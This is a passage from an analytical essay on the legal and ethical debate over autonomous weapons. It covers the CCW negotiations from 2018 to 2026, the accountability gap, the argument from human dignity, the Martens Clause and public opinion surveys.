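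CNA wrote that using autonomous weapons may become a "feasible precaution" under the laws of war if they turn out to make fewer mistakes. The duty to take such precautions, which the groups expect bad actors to ignore, could then lead careful armies towards autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon with the same sensors might satisfy that duty just as well, so CNA's comparison should include one.

The groups have also invoked the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law, to justify a pre-emptive ban. The principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. But if a ban kept armies from using weapons that would reduce casualties, the additional deaths would also be irreversible.

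The principle is little help when either choice may kill people, unless one mistake is easier to correct. The groups have a reasonable case that a mistaken ban would be easier to correct, since states can amend a treaty but can't easily recall weapons that have spread around the world. But the ban they proposed in 2016 covered development as well as use, which would have made it difficult to gather the evidence that might justify lifting it.

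### The dispute in Geneva

The 84 countries that met in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018 made no formal decision. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the Campaign's account of the meeting, 26 countries now supported a ban, while the United States, Britain, France, Israel and Russia rejected any negotiation of new law. China was among the 26 but told the Campaign that it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development or production. If the history of cluster munitions is a guide, such a ban would be fragile, because countries would have stockpiles ready when a war came.

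The CCW did not accept working papers from non-governmental organisations, so the Campaign circulated a briefing note. In it, the Campaign asked states to identify the points where humans must exercise control and to resist any measure weaker than a binding instrument. Its members also objected on moral grounds that week. Shortly before the meeting, the Campaign had released a one-minute animated film, *No country would be safe from fully autonomous weapons*.

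By the autumn of 2026 the groups were pressing states to start negotiating. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the final report of the CCW's expert group a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it thought the report understated the progress made. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published on 12 November, days before the CCW's review conference, warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

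A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how it was weakened on the last night of talks. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

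The states agreed to draft an instrument by consensus over the next two years, but did not settle whether it would be binding. The conference's chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said they still had to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward", as quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

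Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. The Campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology and that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". In 2018 the United States had warned, by contrast, that states would lose ways of protecting civilians if they banned the technology.

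Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them outside the CCW, as others did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States noted in its 2018 paper that it had not joined the cluster munitions treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW could bind a hundred countries without including those most advanced in the technology.

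## Objections that do not depend on the number of deaths

On 9 April 2018, Human Rights Watch told delegates at a CCW meeting that there were legal, technical and security reasons to reject autonomous weapons, but that ethical and moral concerns "trump all". The United States had written its paper on humanitarian benefits for the same meeting. If Human Rights Watch is right, autonomous weapons would be unacceptable even if they saved lives, and the third premise of the casualty-reduction argument is false.

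Suppose soldiers sent into a village would unlawfully kill ten civilians, and an autonomous machine sent instead would unlawfully kill six. Suppose also that these numbers are certain and nothing else about the war changes, so the first two premises hold. The groups can still object that nobody will answer for the six deaths, and that a machine should not decide to kill people at all.

### Who answers for the six deaths

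The groups set out the first objection, which they call the accountability gap, most fully in Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015).

If soldiers had killed the villagers, prosecutors could have charged the ones who fired. But a crime requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, usually intent, and the machine that killed them had no intent. International courts generally try only human beings, and trying machines would achieve little because they can't suffer from a sentence or learn from it.

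A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon intending it to kill civilians is directly responsible. If he expected it to attack only fighters, the groups think he would probably escape conviction, because he neither ordered nor foresaw the killing of civilians. Even a guilty commander might be hard to convict, since he and the programmers could blame each other for what the weapon did.

Prosecutors might then turn to command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do because it has no intent. Even if a court waived that requirement, prosecutors would still have to show that the commander knew of the danger, or had information alarming enough to require an investigation, and that he could have stopped the attack. He could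 not have stopped it if the communications link had failed or the machine had acted too fast. The duty to punish the subordinate afterwards makes no sense for a machine.

The groups asked whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about that robot only, or about every robot of the same model. The second answer seems better if the robots run the same software, because a software fault is probably present in every copy, whereas one soldier's crime reveals little about the rest of the platoon. A commander who sent the same model into another village after one such attack would have a much weaker defence. The groups accept that the accountability gap is widest before the first warning, but they point out that a robot could attack civilians repeatedly before anyone had a duty to stop it.

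The villagers' families could sue for damages instead. The groups examined American law because plaintiffs do unusually well in American courts, so a suit that fails there would probably fail elsewhere. The US government is immune from suits over combat, over events in foreign countries and over policy choices, which probably include its choice of weapons. Its contractors are immune too if they followed detailed government specifications and did not hide a known danger.

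Without these immunities, the families would still have to prove that the machine was defective. The deaths alone would not prove it, because the laws of war permit some civilian deaths, and a machine that works as designed may cause them. The families would also struggle to argue that the weapon was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, because American courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test.

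Much of the gap in civil liability has little to do with autonomy. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, courts barred the passengers' heirs from suing the US government or the maker of the air-defence weapon, even though people had decided to fire. The families of ten villagers killed by soldiers would face the same immunity. Autonomy does remove the soldier whom a criminal court could have convicted, which is a real loss even if many such soldiers never stand trial.

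A government could also pay the families without requiring proof of fault, as no-fault schemes do for people injured by vaccines. The groups doubted that many governments would agree to this. They also objected that this would compensate the victims without holding anyone accountable.

### Deterrence and retribution

The groups want courts to punish individuals partly because punishment deters future crimes. This is a prediction about casualties, so it belongs with the second premise. If commanders and programmers grew careless because they didn't fear punishment, the machine might kill more people in later attacks. But its toll would have to rise from six to ten before soldiers became the safer choice. The army could also correct the software after the first massacre, which might do more than a trial to prevent a second.

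The value of retribution does not depend on how many people die later. The groups argue that punishing an offender recognises that the victims' rights mattered and that someone wronged them. Correcting a weapon's software does not give victims that recognition. In 2016 Human Rights Watch wrote that altering the software of a "convicted" robot would probably leave victims who sought retribution unsatisfied.

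Anderson and Waxman, two American law professors, wrote in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it would be unfortunate to "sacrifice real-world gains" just to ensure that a human can always be held accountable. Human Rights Watch quoted the passage but cut the words "assuming there are any such gains", which makes them sound more certain than they were. Anderson and Waxman would rather hold a whole "side" in a war responsible, through its planning, its rules of engagement and its legal reviews of weapons.

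Human Rights Watch replied that accountability matters in practice because it deters crimes and gives victims redress, and that it is also a legal duty. But the groups had conceded in 2015 that lawyers could "relatively easily" assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon, so the accountability gap they describe concerns individuals.

The appeal to legal duty is also weaker than it looks. States must prosecute war crimes, but there is no war crime if nobody had the guilty state of mind it requires. The same is true when a human-guided missile goes astray because of an unforeseeable fault. The death toll already accounts for deterrence, so the remaining question is whether retribution justifies the loss of four lives.

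The chance to convict a killer is probably not worth four more deaths. Suppose a village has 100 civilians, and none of them knows who will die. Each has a 6 percent chance of being killed if the machine is sent, and a 10 percent chance if soldiers are sent. Few people would accept the higher risk so that a court might convict their killer. The choice would be harder if the machine killed nine people and courts reliably punished soldiers.

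Other critics deny that the gap is so wide. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), the two military lawyers who defended weighing civilian harm in advance, believe that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling it as it happens. In *Out of the Loop*, they focus on the commander who sends the weapon into a particular battle with its programmed limits. Legally, that decision must be reasonable given how well the weapon could assess its surroundings and how quickly they might change. The longer the weapon operates after a human last adjusted it, the harder the decision is to defend.

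A court could therefore ask whether the commander in the village case knew how the machine behaved among civilians. But an unreasonable decision is not necessarily a war crime. The groups hold that a commander is directly guilty only if he intended a crime, and that negligence would lead at most to a civil suit. Some case law requires less than intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, the commander could be guilty if he knew that the machine might well massacre the villagers and sent it anyway. If he had relied on sound tests, he would not be guilty, and it would be unfair to punish him.

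In 2025 Human Rights Watch argued in *A Hazard to Human Rights* that AI widens the accountability gap, because operators can't predict or prevent the harmful decisions of a system they don't understand. The report quoted the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. That comparison may excuse the programmers, but it is a weaker defence for the commander, because sending a weapon he can't predict into a village may itself be reckless. States could close part of the gap by making such reckless use an offence.

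Until they do, much depends on armies' own rules, which a government can cancel much more easily than it can leave a treaty. Anderson and Waxman praised a 2012 Pentagon directive for requiring soldiers to learn how to operate such weapons properly and how to judge when to use them. But Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

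### Dignity

Convicting the commander would not answer the groups' argument from dignity. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) argues that a machine can understand neither the value of a life nor the significance of its loss, so letting it decide to kill violates the victim's dignity. In 2025 Human Rights Watch added that the objection concerns how the decision is made, and would remain even if the machine made no errors. It therefore applies to the lawful killing of an enemy fighter as well as to the deaths of the six villagers.

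Besides arguing that the weapons lack compassion, which the groups also value as a practical restraint on killing, the report gives two main reasons. The first is that only a being who can grasp what death means should decide to inflict it. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom the report quotes, writes that people have access to the "qualitative value of human life" because they are mortal and have experienced loss. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, held that a human being must take on the burden of each death. The second reason, which the Campaign had already given in 2021, is that the weapons turn people into data. Developers decide in advance which patterns will count as a target, and nobody considers the particular person when the weapon fires.

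The village case makes the first reason hard to accept. The soldiers would have been able to understand the value of ten lives and would have taken them anyway. It is hard to believe they would have shown their victims more respect than the machine showed its six victims. Heller (2023) makes the related complaint that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives accurately and reasons calmly, which people in combat rarely do.

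Human Rights Watch acknowledges that soldiers and police officers violate rights, "sometimes egregiously". It argues that people can also uphold rights and face the consequences when they fail, while machines can do neither. This explains why a soldier who murders a villager would deserve blame, but it doesn't show that the villager is better off being killed by a soldier than by a machine.

Heyns thought that if autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence could justify using them. Anderson and Waxman reject the moral objection, though they called it difficult to address because it ends in a principle that one either accepts or does not. They think how reliably a weapon behaves matters more than whether it comes in a human or a mechanical "package". In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they went further and wrote that it would be "morally wrong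 not to seek such gains" in reducing the harms of war. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has also questioned the appeal to dignity, arguing that an autonomous weapon is no more degrading for its victims than a manned one with the same effects.

Many people accept, as Heyns does, that some acts are wrong regardless of how many lives they would save. They believe, for example, that it is wrong to torture a prisoner even to save several people. But the prisoner suffers for other people's benefit, whereas every villager is safer if the army sends the machine. It is therefore hard to justify to the villagers a rule that protects their dignity by making them more likely to die.

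An enemy fighter's position is closer to the prisoner's. The army built the machine to kill him, and he gains nothing from the greater safety of civilians. The argument from dignity is therefore stronger when applied to combatants, although the groups' warnings usually concern civilians. Their proposed ban on weapons that target people would protect both.

### Whether a guided missile is any better

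A missile's guidance system understands death no better than a robot does. Autonomy in weapons is also not new. Deptula's *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* traces it back to the torpedoes of the First World War. The groups can reply that a person chose the missile's target, but a person also chose to send the robot into the village.

The moral difference between a killing by an autonomous weapon and one that a person approves depends on what that person knew about those who would die. An officer who watches a house for two days, learns who is inside and concludes that the attack is justified has at least considered them as people. Approving a set of coordinates in a few seconds involves no such consideration, so the officer's approval does not make the deaths more dignified. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their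 Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, describe automation as a continuum on which the human's part shrinks gradually, so a rule based only on whether a human was involved would miss much of what matters.

If dignity requires someone to consider the people who will die, that supports the groups' demand for meaningful human control. It would also make some attacks with ordinary weapons wrong, such as shelling an area that nobody has observed. The groups could fairly reply that existing disrespect is no reason to add more. But they would still need to explain why dignity justifies banning autonomous weapons and not such shelling, if the shelling kills more people.

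The second reason, about data points, fits this comparison better, because an anti-personnel robot sorts people by their heat or movement and a missile aimed at a building does not. But software that recommends human targets to an officer also sorts people. Human Rights Watch criticises such software, mostly for its errors and biases, but does not count it as an autonomous weapon because a person still decides whether to attack.

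### The Martens Clause and public opinion

The groups use the Martens Clause to turn these moral objections into a legal argument. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the clause at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Its modern form covers both combatants and civilians, and refers to established custom, humanity and public conscience.

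Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has. In August 2018 Human Rights Watch described three readings:

- The clause is only a reminder that customary law still applies when treaties are silent.
- Humanity and public conscience are legal standards in their own right, so a weapon that conflicts with either is unlawful.
- They are guides for interpreting other rules in cases of doubt, as the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese held.

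Only the second reading would make autonomous weapons illegal without a new treaty. The groups also argue that states must at least consider humanity and public conscience when they assess a new weapon. Critics reply that the clause only fills gaps in the law, and Anderson and Waxman point out that the existing laws of war already govern every weapon, including autonomous ones. The groups answer that those laws cover autonomous weapons only in general terms.

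Despite this dispute, the clause has influenced treaty negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch, it weighed heavily in the talks that led to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States disagreed about whether the lasers already broke the core rules of war, but a shared horror of them helped secure the ban.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has described the principles of humanity as requiring compassion and the ability to protect. The machine in the village has no compassion, but it protects four people whom the soldiers would have killed. The ability to protect is partly a matter of casualties, so the machine could meet this requirement better than the soldiers.

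The groups base their argument about public conscience partly on surveys. In a 2013 survey, 68 percent of Americans with a view opposed the move towards fully autonomous weapons, and 48 percent strongly opposed it. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 percent were opposed. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, 56 percent opposed developing and using the weapons. The 68 percent figure excludes people without an opinion, and the 2015 survey averaged fewer than 19 respondents per country, too few to represent opinion in most of them.

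In a later, more reliable poll, Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign around the turn of 2021 and found that 61 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 21 percent favoured them. Opposition therefore seems broad, at least when pollsters describe the weapons in general terms.

People can oppose the weapons without rejecting the third premise, for example because they expect more civilian deaths. In the 2015 survey, 56 percent of respondents opposed the weapons, while 34 percent of all respondents gave the reason that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

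In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz separates whether autonomous weapons would be more effective from whether they are wrong by nature. His survey experiments, published in 2016, suggest that the American public does not make this distinction. Respondents became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them if other countries were doing so. These experiments concerned the safety of soldiers and rivalry between states, so they don't show what people would accept to spare civilians. A poll that asked respondents to choose between six deaths caused by a machine and ten caused by soldiers would test the third premise more directly.
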